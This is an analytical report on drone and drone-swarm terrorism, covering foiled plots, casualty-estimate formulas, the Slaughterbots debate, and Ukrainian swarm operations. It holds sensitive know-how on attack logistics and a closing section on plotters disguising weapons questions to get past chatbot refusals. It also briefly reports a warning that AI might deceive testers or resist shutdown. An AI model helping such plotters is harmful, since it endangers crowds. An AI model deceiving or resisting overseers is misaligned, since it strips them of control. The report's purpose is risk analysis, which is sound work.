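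Plotters have generally lacked explosives. The main exception is a case in Queensland, Australia, where police arrested seven people in November 2025 and found 20 kilograms of explosive material, homemade guns and a bomb mounted on a drone. Paterson and Khalil do not name a target, so it is unclear whether the group meant to attack a crowd.

| Case | What the drone was for | How far preparation had gone | What ended it |
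|---|---|---|---|
| **White House, 2026** (alleged) | Driving a crowd towards gunmen | Guns and plans, but no confirmed drone | A mother's call to the police |
| **Nashville, 2024** | Bombing a substation | A working drone and an inert bomb | Informants and undercover FBI employees |
| **Michigan, 2025** (alleged) | Surveillance before a shooting | A working, unarmed drone | Undercover FBI employees |
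| **Phoenix, 2024** (alleged) | Bombing a parade | Unclear | Arrest; source of the lead unclear |
| **Queensland, 2025** (alleged) | Carrying a bomb to an unknown target | A bomb mounted on a drone | A counter-terrorism operation |
| **Belgium, 2025** (alleged) | Carrying a "load" to attack politicians | Some 3D-printed parts | Arrests; source of the lead unclear |
| **Britain, 2023** | Supplying Islamic State abroad | A 3D-printed prototype | Arrest; source of the lead unclear |
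| **Kuwait, 2026** (alleged) | Unclear; the cell's targets were infrastructure | At least six small drones | Arrests by Kuwaiti intelligence |

Some of the cases in these studies have little to do with attacks from the air. The British suspect, an engineering student called Mohamed Al Bared, meant to send his drone to fighters in a war zone. In Indonesia, police found a small drone among the belongings of Islamic State supporters plotting to attack the Pope in 2024, and Dass thinks it was probably for surveillance. An Islamic State cell in the Indian state of Gujarat received guns flown across the border by drone.

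Dass explains that a lone attacker might want a drone because it can get past a fence or guards while its pilot stays at a safe distance. Islamic State's supporters have circulated drone manuals online since April 2024, and the group published posters calling for drone attacks on that year's Paris Olympics. Dass thinks panic could do more harm than the explosion, since a small drone cannot carry much. Some suspects had relevant training. The two named in the Belgian case were students of cybersecurity and of defence, and Al Bared was working on a doctorate.

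### Why foiled plots can mislead

In the three American cases with a detailed public record, the plotters exposed themselves by looking for help. The White House group recruited strangers on TikTok, Philippi needed explosives, and Said wanted accomplices. Any new contact might have been an informant. Proper's family also became alarmed, but over gun purchases rather than drone parts. The only known mechanical failure was in Roa's car, and no counter-drone system or drone seller raised the alarm in any of the three cases.

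Foiled plots are poor evidence that people who plan drone attacks are usually careless, because careless plotters are easier to catch. Suppose ten groups plan attacks. Eight talk freely online and two keep quiet, and the police catch seven of the eight but neither of the quiet two. Every foiled plot would then involve careless talk, even though a fifth of the groups were careful. The quiet groups would appear in the record only if they attacked.

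Some plotters have escaped notice. The gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 had flown a drone over his targets beforehand, and someone used one for reconnaissance before one of the two attempts on Trump's life in 2024. The attackers in Caracas launched two armed drones. Other plotters have dropped the idea of using drones. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, looked into using a remote-controlled helicopter to spread chemical or biological weapons, but released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 without one.

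Police tactics also affect how advanced a foiled plot looks. When officers step in early, as in Ohio, the plotters may look incompetent because they ran out of time. An undercover operation can make a plotter look more capable than he is. The FBI let Philippi get within minutes of a launch because its employees knew the bomb was harmless, and he might never have got that far alone.

Paterson and Khalil write that the number of violent plots involving drones has risen sharply over the past five years. Their evidence is a list of cases, not a yearly count, and it mixes bombings with surveillance. A rise is plausible because drones have become cheaper and easier to fly. But suspects are also more likely now to own a drone for ordinary reasons, and the police are more likely to mention it when they find one.

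Successful attacks are much harder to miss than plots. If someone had killed dozens of people with small drones in a city at peace, the whole world would know. The absence of any such attack is therefore a better guide than the list of foiled plots to how many capable people have tried so far, though it is a weaker guide to how many will try in future.

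## How many people could a drone swarm kill?

Nobody has attacked a crowd with a true swarm, so every estimate of the harm one could do is a calculation or a guess. Published estimates range from several hundred people killed to everyone alive. They differ mostly because writers assume very different numbers of drones, but also because some assume that every drone launched kills somebody.

### The *Slaughterbots* debate

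The best-known estimate comes from *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute fictional film released in November 2017 by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. In the film, a company executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a person's face, flies to them and kills them with a small explosive charge. The executive boasts that $25 million worth of these drones can kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and student activists. The film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018, according to Kallenborn.

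In a city of a million people, the executive's $25 million would be enough to kill half the population only if each drone cost no more than $50 and none failed. If one drone in ten succeeded, the price would have to fall to $5. Ordinary camera drones cost more than that, and they don't carry weapons or search for faces. The film assumes a future in which mass production has made such machines very cheap.

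Paul Scharre, who had led the group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, objected within weeks. He called the film "very much science fiction" in an article that his think tank, CNAS (2017), excerpted. He accepted that the technology existed, but disputed four other things the film takes for granted, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) lists:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
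- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful". He pointed out that chicken wire would stop the film's drones. It could protect a building whose owner expects an attack, but would be much less useful for a crowd in a park. He was less reassuring about small attacks than his article's title, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, suggests. He thought nobody could prevent terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as nobody can prevent them from driving cars into crowds.

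In January 2018, Russell and three co-authors replied that autonomous weapons could plausibly become "scalable weapons of mass destruction". Russell explained in *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), a conversation recorded by the Future of Life Institute, that a system is scalable if a thousand times as much hardware does a thousand times as much work. Rifles aren't scalable because somebody has to aim each one, so an army needs more soldiers to kill more people. If a weapon finds its own victims, the number of deaths depends on how many weapons the attacker can buy.

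In his last reply, which CNAS (2018) excerpted, Scharre pointed out that both sides agreed on what engineers could build and disagreed mainly about how governments and other institutions would react. He expected drone attacks to become more frequent, larger and more autonomous, and eventually to involve true swarms. He still thought it unlikely that groups without state backing would reach a scale that deserved the phrase "weapons of mass destruction".

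Russell doubts that armies could keep such weapons to themselves once factories were making them by the million. He points to the Kalashnikov rifle, of which about 75 million are in private hands. He thinks nobody can stop people from making tens of autonomous weapons and using them for terrorism. But he thinks wiping out a city or an ethnic group would take a couple of hundred thousand, which would require industrial production that governments can regulate. He and Scharre disagree less about what a small group could do than their titles suggest.

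Events since then have partly supported both Russell and Scharre. Three years after the film, a commenter on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* argued that nobody seemed to be developing such drones, so they were probably neither easy to make nor very useful. By 2021, Russell could name a counterexample, a Turkish drone whose maker advertised face recognition and autonomous strikes, although it was the size of a football. According to the blog post *Drones* (2024), the war in Ukraine had not produced slaughterbots by December 2024, but it had cut the cost of a precise strike by 90 to 99 percent. That supports Russell's case, which depends on falling prices. Scharre's forecast about non-state groups has also held so far.

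### Are armed swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Kallenborn takes Russell's claim further and argues that some swarms belong in the same legal and political category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He limits the claim to armed swarms that choose their own targets. Because the category has no agreed definition, he identifies three reasons people treat the traditional weapons as special.

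One criterion for a weapon of mass destruction is the amount of harm it can do. Kallenborn argues that a swarm can meet any threshold, because its owner can always add drones. A second, moral criterion is whether the weapon can spare civilians. Traditional weapons of mass destruction cannot, and he thinks autonomous swarms cannot either, because software struggles to tell a farmer with a rake from a soldier with a rifle. A drone that misidentifies a target might also pass the error to the rest of the swarm. The third criterion is how the weapon kills. Traditional ones kill through disease, poisoning or radiation. He accepts that swarms do not meet this criterion, because their explosives work like any others.

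Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reaches the same conclusion on legal grounds. She argues that nobody could meaningfully control thousands of drones at once, so a swarm of that size would be indiscriminate by nature. She imagines one drone mistaking a school bus for a target and the others then attacking every school bus they find. But she accepts that the law sets no threshold of destruction for a weapon of mass destruction, and that a small cluster of drones would not count as one.

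Calling swarms weapons of mass destruction would have practical effects. Two treaties ban such weapons from the seabed and outer space without defining the term, so they would cover swarms automatically. The label might also affect decisions about war. *In Defense of 'WMD'* (Kallenborn, 2020) cites a 2012 poll in which 17 per cent of Americans favoured military intervention in Syria, rising to 63 per cent if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people.

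There are several good objections to calling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction. Some critics told Kallenborn that the term should mean only nuclear weapons, and he doesn't dispute that those are far more destructive. He also concedes that swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction and easier to defend against. The UN's 1946 definition covers future weapons only if they are "comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or the other weapons it lists, which include chemical ones. A swarm of fifty drones would be far less destructive than an atomic bomb, but so would many chemical attacks.

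Another problem with the argument from scale is that it applies equally to truck bombs. Ten thousand of them would pass any threshold, but outside American criminal law, nobody calls a truck bomb a weapon of mass destruction for that reason. If anything sets a swarm apart, it is how few people are needed to use one, as Russell argued.

The moral argument has held up less well, because machine vision has improved greatly since 2020, when Kallenborn expected reliable discrimination to need near-human judgement that was a long way off. The argument also has little bearing on the death toll, because someone who wants to massacre a crowd has no interest in sparing civilians. A swarm that attacks the wrong things may kill fewer people than one that works properly. Scharre noted that the drones in *Slaughterbots* discriminate quite well, since they kill the people on their list.

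Knowing whether an armed swarm counts as a weapon of mass destruction therefore does little to predict how many people a particular attack would kill. Kallenborn also acknowledges this in a short article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, where he calls the actual harm "highly context dependent". As a rule of thumb, he starts to think of mass destruction at 1,000 armed drones, but he calls for proper modelling to replace that number.

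Kallenborn and Russell also disagree about chemical and biological payloads. Kallenborn worries that drones could make these weapons more controllable, which would remove one of the reasons armies gave them up. But he also stresses that such weapons have rarely come close to their theoretical death tolls, and that well-funded groups have failed to make them. Aum Shinrikyo had resources of around a billion dollars by his estimate, and its biological programme was still a fiasco. Better drones would not solve this problem if the main obstacle is the agent. Russell thinks past failures are a poor guide to autonomous weapons, because no company sells chemical or biological weapons, while several already sell autonomous drones. But the sale of drones is no reason to think the agents have become easier to get.

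### One drone for every person alive

The largest number in this literature comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what might happen if AI began to do most scientific research. The paper claims that one lethal, insect-sized drone for every living person would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar.

The paper allows each drone a box measuring 4 by 4 by 2 centimetres and gives its volume as 16 cubic centimetres, but the correct figure is 32. Ten billion drones would therefore fill 320,000 cubic metres, which is more than the hangar's 250,000. They would still fit in a larger building. Boeing's factory at Everett, near Seattle, encloses about 13 million cubic metres, and the drones would take up about 2.5% of it.

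The main obstacles, however, would be making the drones and getting each one to a victim, not fitting them in a hangar. Factories make more than ten billion bullets a year by common estimates, enough to kill everyone alive, and those would fit in the hangar too. Bullets do not threaten humanity with extinction, because somebody has to carry each one within range of a victim and aim it. MacAskill and Moorhouse's drones would have to do that themselves. Each would need enough energy to reach its victim from its starting point, and would have to find that person among eight billion others, indoors or out, while the survivors took cover and governments fought back. Making ten billion drones at four million a year, roughly the capacity that Ukraine claimed for 2025, would take 2,500 years.

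MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that anyone could do this now. They imagine AI compressing a century of technological progress into a decade, followed by robots that build factories and more robots, so that industrial output doubles every few years or even every few months. Producing ten billion drones might then be realistic. The hangar example shows that a weapon able to kill everyone need not be large, but it does not show what a handful of people could do with the drones on sale today.

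### The structure of an estimate

Any estimate of direct deaths from a drone attack, however it is worded, multiplies four numbers:

Deaths = drones launched × share that arrive × share that work × deaths per working drone

The share of drones that arrive accounts for everything that can go wrong on the way, including crashes, lost signals, bad weather and successful defence, and the share that work accounts for weapons that fail. The average number of deaths per working drone can be well below one, because many explosions injure people without killing anyone, or above one if people are close together.

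The numbers in the next table are invented. They are round figures that show how the formula behaves.

| | High case | Low case | Low case with deadlier drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drones launched** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Share that arrive** | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| **Share that work** | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| **Deaths per working drone** | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| **Deaths** | 81 | 3 | 75 |

The high and low cases use the same number of drones, but the high toll is 27 times the low one. Arrival differs by a factor of 3, reliability by 1.8 and lethality by 5, and these differences multiply. Two analysts who disagree moderately about each step can therefore reach very different tolls. Most of the drones in the last column fail, but the toll is almost as high as in the first column because each drone that works kills five people. An estimate that gives only the number of drones omits most of the factors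 that determine the toll.

The same formula gives the average number of deaths per drone implied by each published claim. It is the claimed number of deaths divided by the number of drones launched, including those that fail.

In the 2021 conversation, Russell used a truck bomb that kills 50 to 100 people as his example of a typical terrorist attack, and he expected 20 or 30 armed drones over a crowd to kill ten times as many. Kallenborn estimated in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that 39,000 armed drones would be needed to match the bombing of Nagasaki. He had spoken of a million in his conversation with Russell.

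| Claim | Drones | Deaths | Deaths per drone launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Russell: attack on a crowd** | 20 to 30 | 500 to 1,000 | 17 to 50 |
| **Kallenborn: matching Nagasaki, in the article** | 39,000 | 39,000 to 80,000 | 1 to 2 |
| **Kallenborn: matching Nagasaki, in conversation** | 1 million | 39,000 to 80,000 | 0.04 to 0.08 |
| **MacAskill and Moorhouse: a drone for everyone** | 10 billion | Up to 8.2 billion | 0.8 |

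Russell's figure is the most relevant to a small group and the hardest to believe. The deadliest strike on record that probably involved one small drone, on the bus at Marhanets, killed nine people. The drones in Russell's attack would have to kill about two to six times as many each, on average, counting any that crashed or misfired. Much larger drones could do that, but for small ones his total, which he gave off the cuff, looks several times too high. Kallenborn's figure of 39,000 drones matches the lowest death toll he cites for Nagasaki, so he seems to have assumed that each drone would kill one person and none would fail. The figure he gave in speech, a million drones, is more realistic because it allows for more than nine in ten to kill no one.

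The parts of the formula affect one another, so doubling the number of drones need not double the deaths. A larger attack might saturate the defences, which would raise the share of drones that arrive. But people run and take cover after the first explosion, so later drones would probably kill fewer. The formula also gives only an average, which can differ from the result of any actual attack. For example, if all the drones run the same software and there is a one in ten chance of a fault that grounds them all, the average toll falls by a tenth, but an actual attack would either go ahead at full strength or kill nobody.

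Counting only deaths also leaves out much of the harm. In the official count from Homs, about three people were injured for every one killed. At that ratio, the low case would result in three deaths and nine injuries, below the threshold for a mass-casualty attack, and the high case would result in more than 300 people killed or injured. Kallenborn and colleagues likewise place mass casualties at the high end of what terrorists with several drones might cause.

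### Lorries, guns and bombs

A hundred drones sounds like a weapon of a new order, but people have killed comparable numbers with much simpler means.

| Attack | Means | People killed | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nice, 2016** | A lorry | 86 | One driver |
| **Utøya, Norway, 2011** | Guns | 69 | One gunman |
| **Las Vegas, 2017** | Guns | 60, including later deaths | One gunman |
| **Oklahoma City, 1995** | A truck bomb | 168 | One bomber, with an accomplice |
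| **Mogadishu, 2017** | A truck bomb | 587, by an official count | Al-Shabaab, according to the government |

With the invented figures above, an attacker would need about 106 drones in the high case and about 2,900 in the low case to kill as many people as the lorry driver did in Nice. A driver needs no explosives or skill with electronics. Kallenborn himself says that a terrorist who simply wants to kill can use a knife or a car. Large vehicles can also carry far more explosive than small drones, which is why the worst truck bombs have killed hundreds.

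This comparison may understate what drones could do. The table lists the worst cases among thousands of attacks, but most people who drive into crowds or open fire kill a few victims or none. Drone attacks on civilians outside wars have been so rare that nobody knows what their worst case is, and the average may be a poor guide to it. Drones can also cross barriers that stop a lorry, so they might make possible some attacks that would otherwise not happen, even if they killed fewer people than a lorry would in an open street.

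### How panic and crushing add deaths

The formula counts only the people the drones kill directly. People in a crowd can also die while fleeing, and those deaths must be added separately because they depend very little on how many drones arrive.

People in a crush usually die because they cannot breathe. When there are more than about six people per square metre, they can no longer choose where to move, and pressure passes through the crowd in waves. Those at the back keep pushing towards an exit because they cannot see that people at the front have fallen or are trapped against a wall. Calling this "panic" is slightly misleading, since each person may be behaving sensibly. A crush can happen even without a threat, as in Seoul in 2022, when 159 people died in a narrow alley full of Halloween visitors.

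False alarms in crowds have caused very different amounts of harm. In Baghdad in August 2005, a rumour of a suicide bomber spread among Shia pilgrims on a bridge over the Tigris, and more than 900 people died, many by drowning. In Turin in June 2017, a scare among football fans watching a match on a big screen injured more than 1,500 people but killed only a few. Many other scares at public events have caused nothing worse than bruises.

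Whether running saves lives depends largely on the place. People who run across open ground spread out, which may save lives because each later explosion reaches fewer of them. At a bridge, a staircase or a locked gate, they crowd together, and more of them may die. Organisers can reduce the danger from any kind of alarm by limiting how many people enter, keeping exits wide and clear, and giving calm instructions early.

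A crowd crush matters more in a small drone attack than in a large one. If the drones kill 81 people directly, a crush might add to that toll, but in the low case, with three direct deaths, it could cause most of the deaths. The men accused of plotting against the White House fight allegedly counted on a frightened crowd but expected gunmen to do most of the killing, so an estimate based only on the drones and their explosives would have missed the main danger in that plan.

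## What does automation change for a small group of attackers?

Automation mainly reduces the number of pilots that attackers need. Software can fly a drone along a route, keep it on a target and coordinate it with others, but it cannot obtain explosives or keep a plot secret. Most known plotters in countries at peace failed at one of those two tasks, so better software would probably not have helped them. Automation matters more to a group that already has weapons but too few skilled people to use them.

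### Which tasks software can take over

The table divides the work of an attack between software and people.

| Task | What software can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Piloting** | Keep the aircraft level and fly a planned route | Plan the flight and deal with surprises |
| **Navigating without a signal** | Keep some drones on course when satellite navigation or the radio link fails | Prepare the drone for this in advance |
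| **Staying on a target** | Follow an object that a person has selected | Select the object, in most systems now in use |
| **Coordinating several aircraft** | Prevent collisions and divide up the work | Supervise, and step in when something fails |
| **Obtaining explosives** | Almost nothing | Nearly all of it |
| **Assembly and testing** | Simulate some flights | Build the equipment and find out whether it works |
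| **Secrecy** | Reduce the number of accomplices | Avoid notice while buying, building and testing |

Even armies rarely automate an entire attack. In Ukraine, AI handles single functions such as navigation or tracking but does not usually find, select and attack a target by itself, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

Automated piloting saves the most labour on long flights. Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bomber drones, attacks targets 35 to 60 kilometres away, and each drone flies for over 25 minutes in each direction. A mass raid used to need a pilot for every drone. According to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, one pilot can now handle up to five, connecting to each for a few minutes to line up its strike. Automation would save far less of a pilot's time on a two-minute flight across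 a town. Because the pilot lines up the strikes one after another, the five drones don't all arrive at once and are less likely to saturate a defence.

Terminal guidance helps in the last moments of a flight, when a pilot is most likely to miss or lose the signal. Maksym Savanevskyi, whose company, The Fourth Law, makes such software, told Ukrainian journalists that it increases the effectiveness of a cheap radio-controlled drone two to four times. If the share of drones that arrive doubled, the invented low case in the casualty table would rise from three deaths to six. But Savanevskyi has a commercial interest in the estimate, and much of the benefit comes from overcoming jamming, which is far heavier at the front than in a city at peace.

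Automation can also create work. Yevhen Lesin, of a Ukrainian drone brigade, warned against autonomy for its own sake, saying that launching drones automatically from ground robots causes technical problems and requires more people. A small group would have to solve such problems without an army's technicians, and every outdoor test would risk drawing attention.

The strongest argument that automation helps terrorists is that it makes an attack easier to keep secret. The Strategist's *Terrorists are adapting to new drone technology. Australia must follow* (2025) points out that terrorist networks keep their members apart to avoid detection, which makes it hard to coordinate several pilots. If software flies the drones, the group needs fewer risky calls and meetings, and fewer pilots who might back out or inform on the others.

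Automation would have helped some plotters more than others. In the White House case, software that replaced the drone operator in each of the five alleged teams would still have left ten people to recruit. In Nashville, Skyler Philippi could already fly his drone alone but lacked explosives. The Strategist warns against overstating the danger from explosives, which Australia controls tightly.

### Swarm software in Ukraine

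Ukrainian forces began using software from a local company, Swarmer, around 2024, first to lay mines and later to attack Russian soldiers and equipment. A September 2025 Wall Street Journal report, carried by To Vima, describes a common mission in which one drone scouts and two carry small bombs. An operator gives them an area to search and permission to attack what they find there. The drones' software then chooses which one will strike and when, and it can adapt if one runs low on battery.

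Three drones that coordinate this way are a swarm as the term is used here. An officer said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Other units had used up to eight, and the company had tested 25. Analysts told the newspaper they knew of no earlier routine use of swarms in combat. Israeli officers said in 2021 that they had used a swarm in Gaza, but the Israeli military appears not to have discussed the subject since.

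Robert Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, told the newspaper that the Ukrainian operations fall short of what many people would consider a full swarm, which might be hundreds of drones moving together and reacting intelligently. In 2026 he wrote in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that nobody had used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. He prefers to describe the current technology as one operator controlling several machines.

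This disagreement is partly about definitions, since three drones can be a swarm if the definition ignores size. But Tollast is right about scale. A hundred missions with three drones each is about 300 flights, while Ukraine made over 1.5 million drones in 2024. So far, the war has shown only that small swarms can work.

A mission with the software needs a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. The officer said that the same mission without it would need nine people. That is a large saving for an army short of soldiers, but three people for three drones is still more than the word "swarm" suggests. The software also raised the cost of each drone, and at one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network.

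More recent systems let one operator control several drones at once. In January 2026, the American company Auterion, which had already demonstrated a group attack with chalk, announced a live-fire test on a military range in Florida. Army Recognition reported that one operator directed several drones against several targets at the same time. In November, *Multi-drone control* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, described a system that lets an operator mark an area on a map while software plans routes for the group. The drones fly there without GPS, and the operator takes over each one only in the final minutes.

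The ministry reports that one battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month of using the system. It also calls the drones "invulnerable" to electronic warfare, but a month of deliveries cannot prove that. Carrying supplies to a fixed place also does not require several drones to arrive together.

All these projects relied on resources that a small group would lack. Ukraine's army supplied Swarmer with drones, munitions, trained crews and a place to test and fail repeatedly, and American investors supplied money. Each Ukrainian drone operator also depends on drivers, engineers and specialists in communications and explosives, according to RUSI. Most of these cheap drones still have one operator each, often with several other people involved, according to a separate guest commentary for RUSI. A small group that obtained swarm software would therefore still lack the other resources that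 make it work in Ukraine.

### The strike on Russian airbases in June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian airbases with 117 small FPV drones that it had smuggled into Russia by lorry. Some of the bases were thousands of kilometres from Ukraine. The attack, called Operation Spiderweb, is the best-known example of many small drones striking together far from a front line.

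Ukraine's drone attack was mostly the work of human pilots. President Volodymyr Zelensky wrote that the 117 drones had "a corresponding number of drone operators", according to ThePrint. The SBU's head, Vasyl Maliuk, said he had picked the best operators available and assigned each a specific aircraft to hit, Stars and Stripes (2025) reported.

Software did play some part in the attack. The SBU said some drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route using AI, according to Janes. Federico Borsari, writing for CEPA, an American think tank, thinks image recognition may have guided the final approach, but he found no direct evidence of it. The Strategist goes further than the SBU, saying that the 117 drones used terminal guidance to stay on target after jamming cut off their pilots. None of these accounts describes the drones exchanging information, so this was a multi-drone attack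 with some automation, not a swarm.

The preparations took more than 18 months. Forces News reported that the SBU recruited lorry drivers who didn't know what they were carrying, and secretly checked that none had links to Russian intelligence. The SBU also bribed Russian customs agents. The people who made the drones didn't know what the operation was, and other teams knew only their own part. Borsari concludes that the attack succeeded because of planning, creativity and deception rather than advanced hardware.

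Kallenborn and John Sullivan, a retired police officer who studies terrorism, write in HSToday's *From Autonomy to Swarms* that an attack this complex would be "quite difficult" for anyone but a state. Israel also relied on its intelligence service when it launched smuggled drones inside Iran later that month. A group attacking a crowd in its own country would avoid some of the difficulties, because it wouldn't have to cross a hostile border or strike a military base. But it would have no intelligence service to vet its helpers and no stock of munitions, and it would struggle to hide the purpose of the work from its own members.

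The results also show that far more drones can be launched than hit their targets. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials put the number at up to 20, with about ten destroyed, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). That is one aircraft hit for about every three drones launched on Ukraine's count, or every six on the American one. The share of drones that struck something would be higher if several hit the same aircraft. These pilots were specially selected and their targets were large parked aircraft, so amateurs would probably do worse.

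### Did a drone choose its own victims in Libya?

A case from Libya raises a different possibility, a drone that finds and attacks people without a pilot. In 2020, the UN-recognised government, backed by Turkey, attacked forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from around Tripoli. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that drones and other weapons had "hunted down" the retreating forces. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish multi-rotor drone that explodes on impact, among these weapons and described it as a lethal autonomous weapon.

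The panel wrote that the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, but it did not show that any had done so on that occasion, or that a Kargu-2 had killed anybody. It also used the phrase "remotely engaged", which could mean that people were in control. Many news reports still presented the incident as the first time a machine had decided by itself to kill someone. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone could not attack unless an operator told it to.

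Investigators cannot easily tell from wreckage whether a drone acted autonomously, because the same aircraft may fly with or without a pilot. They would need its software records or a reliable account from its operators. There is therefore good evidence that someone used a weapon advertised as autonomous in the Libyan case, but only weak evidence that it acted autonomously.

State support is much less in doubt. A Turkish defence company developed the Kargu-2, and Turkey also supplied the Tripoli government with larger armed drones, air defences and military advisers. A small group would have to get a finished Kargu-2 from a government or on the black market. If it tried to build an equivalent, it would also need to make the recognition software work reliably.

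### Why automated target recognition makes mistakes

Developers usually train recognition software on many labelled images and then test it on others that they have held back. Colijn and Podar (2025) explain in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that a good test score can mislead because the held-back images come from the same collection as the training images. The test therefore shows little about how the software will perform in places or conditions that the collection leaves out. The software may also become less accurate as the world changes, for example when an army adopts new uniforms.

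Colijn and Podar offer arguments and imagined scenarios, not test results. In one, a surveillance drone told to track enemy movements follows aid convoys instead. They also warn that AI might deceive its testers or resist being switched off. Those concerns apply to much more general systems than software that picks out shapes in a camera image, but the problem of unfamiliar conditions affects simple software too.

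Software errors would hinder an attack on a crowd less than an attack on a particular politician. An assassin needs software that can pick out one face, and an army needs software that can distinguish a soldier from a civilian. Both are much harder than recognising that something is a person. Errors would still waste some drones on the wrong objects. A small group would also struggle to learn how often its software failed, because it could not rehearse in realistic conditions without being seen.

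### Is it still hard to coordinate many drones?

Anyone can order fifty drones online. In 2022, Kallenborn and colleagues identified two ways for a group to control that many. It could find and train many pilots, or it could obtain software that coordinates the aircraft. A large organisation might manage to find and train the pilots, but they thought this "all but impossible" for one person or a small cell. Using the software requires drones that can combine data from several sensors and work out how to move as a group.

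Their longer study, *A Plague of Locusts* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022), weighs these difficulties against what terrorists might gain, such as mass casualties, precision and publicity. According to a summary of the study, it also lists a steep learning curve and a risk of failure. They considered jihadists and other Middle Eastern militants the most likely users, because several of these groups had already flown single drones. Such groups might develop the technology themselves, get it from a friendly state, steal it or acquire it through a cyberattack.

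The part of their argument about human attention has weakened most. They relied on Cummings and Mitchell's 2008 limit of about four drones per operator. A 2007 study also predicted that nobody could reliably control more than five, even with perfect autonomous systems, but according to RUSI, one person can now control 100. The early studies assumed that the operator had to keep watching each aircraft. When software avoids collisions and plans routes, the operator can supervise the group and deal only with exceptions.

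Most of the increase in numbers came before 2022, however. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one ground station in 2015, and the Pentagon launched about 100 from fighter jets the following year. Kallenborn and colleagues knew that states could do this. Since then, the technology has mainly become cheaper and moved from demonstrations into regular use. RUSI attributes much of this change to civilian products, including openly available software and better processors, which are harder to confine to armies than a secret weapon would be.

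Cost still limits what a small group could do. Andrii Chulyk, who runs the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, estimated that an AI drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. A piloted night-flying drone with terminal guidance costs about $700, according to Euromaidan Press. One suspect in the White House case allegedly budgeted $1,300 for all the group's drones and explosives, less than Chulyk's estimate for a single swarming drone.

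States also have trouble coordinating drones. RUSI cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of larger drones, sent without good mission-planning software, are less efficient than smaller salvos. Adding drones does not help much if they arrive at the wrong time or get in one another's way.

The Strategist considers the coordination problem largely solved, because one operator can send dozens of drones along programmed routes. It adds that Islamic State and Hezbollah have reportedly used such routes. But the attack on Russian bases in Syria showed that programmed routes were available well before 2022. Kallenborn has only partly changed his view. He and Sullivan wrote in 2025 that non-state groups can increasingly launch many drones at once, but swarming would still make an attack more expensive and difficult.

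On balance, the difficulty of coordinating drones is no longer a strong reason to dismiss the risk of an attack with around ten of them. Flying ten drones to fixed places takes much less skill than making fifty respond to one another, which nobody without state backing is known to have done. The number of people needed to fly the drones has fallen faster than the number needed to build, arm and test them.

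### Help from general AI models

General AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, could answer a plotter's questions or help control the drones. There is better evidence for the first use.

Kempkey and colleagues divide the expected harm from terrorism into three factors: how often people attempt attacks, how often they succeed, and how severe the results are. They judge it "likely or probable" that AI will increase the first two, because a model can give a lone plotter advice that once required an accomplice. That phrase means a chance of roughly 55 to 75 per cent on the British government scale they use. They consider an increase in severity only a "realistic possibility", because AI does not remove the physical barriers to an attack.

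These judgements concern the direction of change, and Kempkey and colleagues warn that the effect could be small. They are moderately confident because there are documented cases of plotters using AI. Police in Las Vegas, for example, said that a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He was the only person to die. The case shows that attackers consult chatbots, but he may not have needed one, since he had military training and could have searched the web.

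There is less evidence about controlling drones. In 2023, Microsoft researchers used ChatGPT to turn plain-English requests into code that flew a small drone, and they recommended that a person check the code first. A general-purpose model like ChatGPT adds little to the flying itself, because a drone's own electronics already handle it. It could be more useful for planning flights or adapting software, which might reduce a group's need for a programmer. The group could not learn from it whether the finished drone would work outdoors.

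The main AI companies forbid this kind of help. OpenAI's usage policy, as revised in October 2025, bans the use of its models to develop, obtain or use weapons, including conventional ones. Anthropic also prohibits help with weapons and explosives. The companies train their models to refuse such requests, and they look for accounts that break the rules, but a plotter can disguise a question as ordinary hobby or engineering work. When people download a model and run it themselves, the developer cannot watch for misuse or close an account.

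AI safety tests concentrate on larger disasters. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests for severe risks, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A drone attack that killed fifty people would fall well below that threshold, so a model could pass these tests without anyone measuring how much it would help with one.

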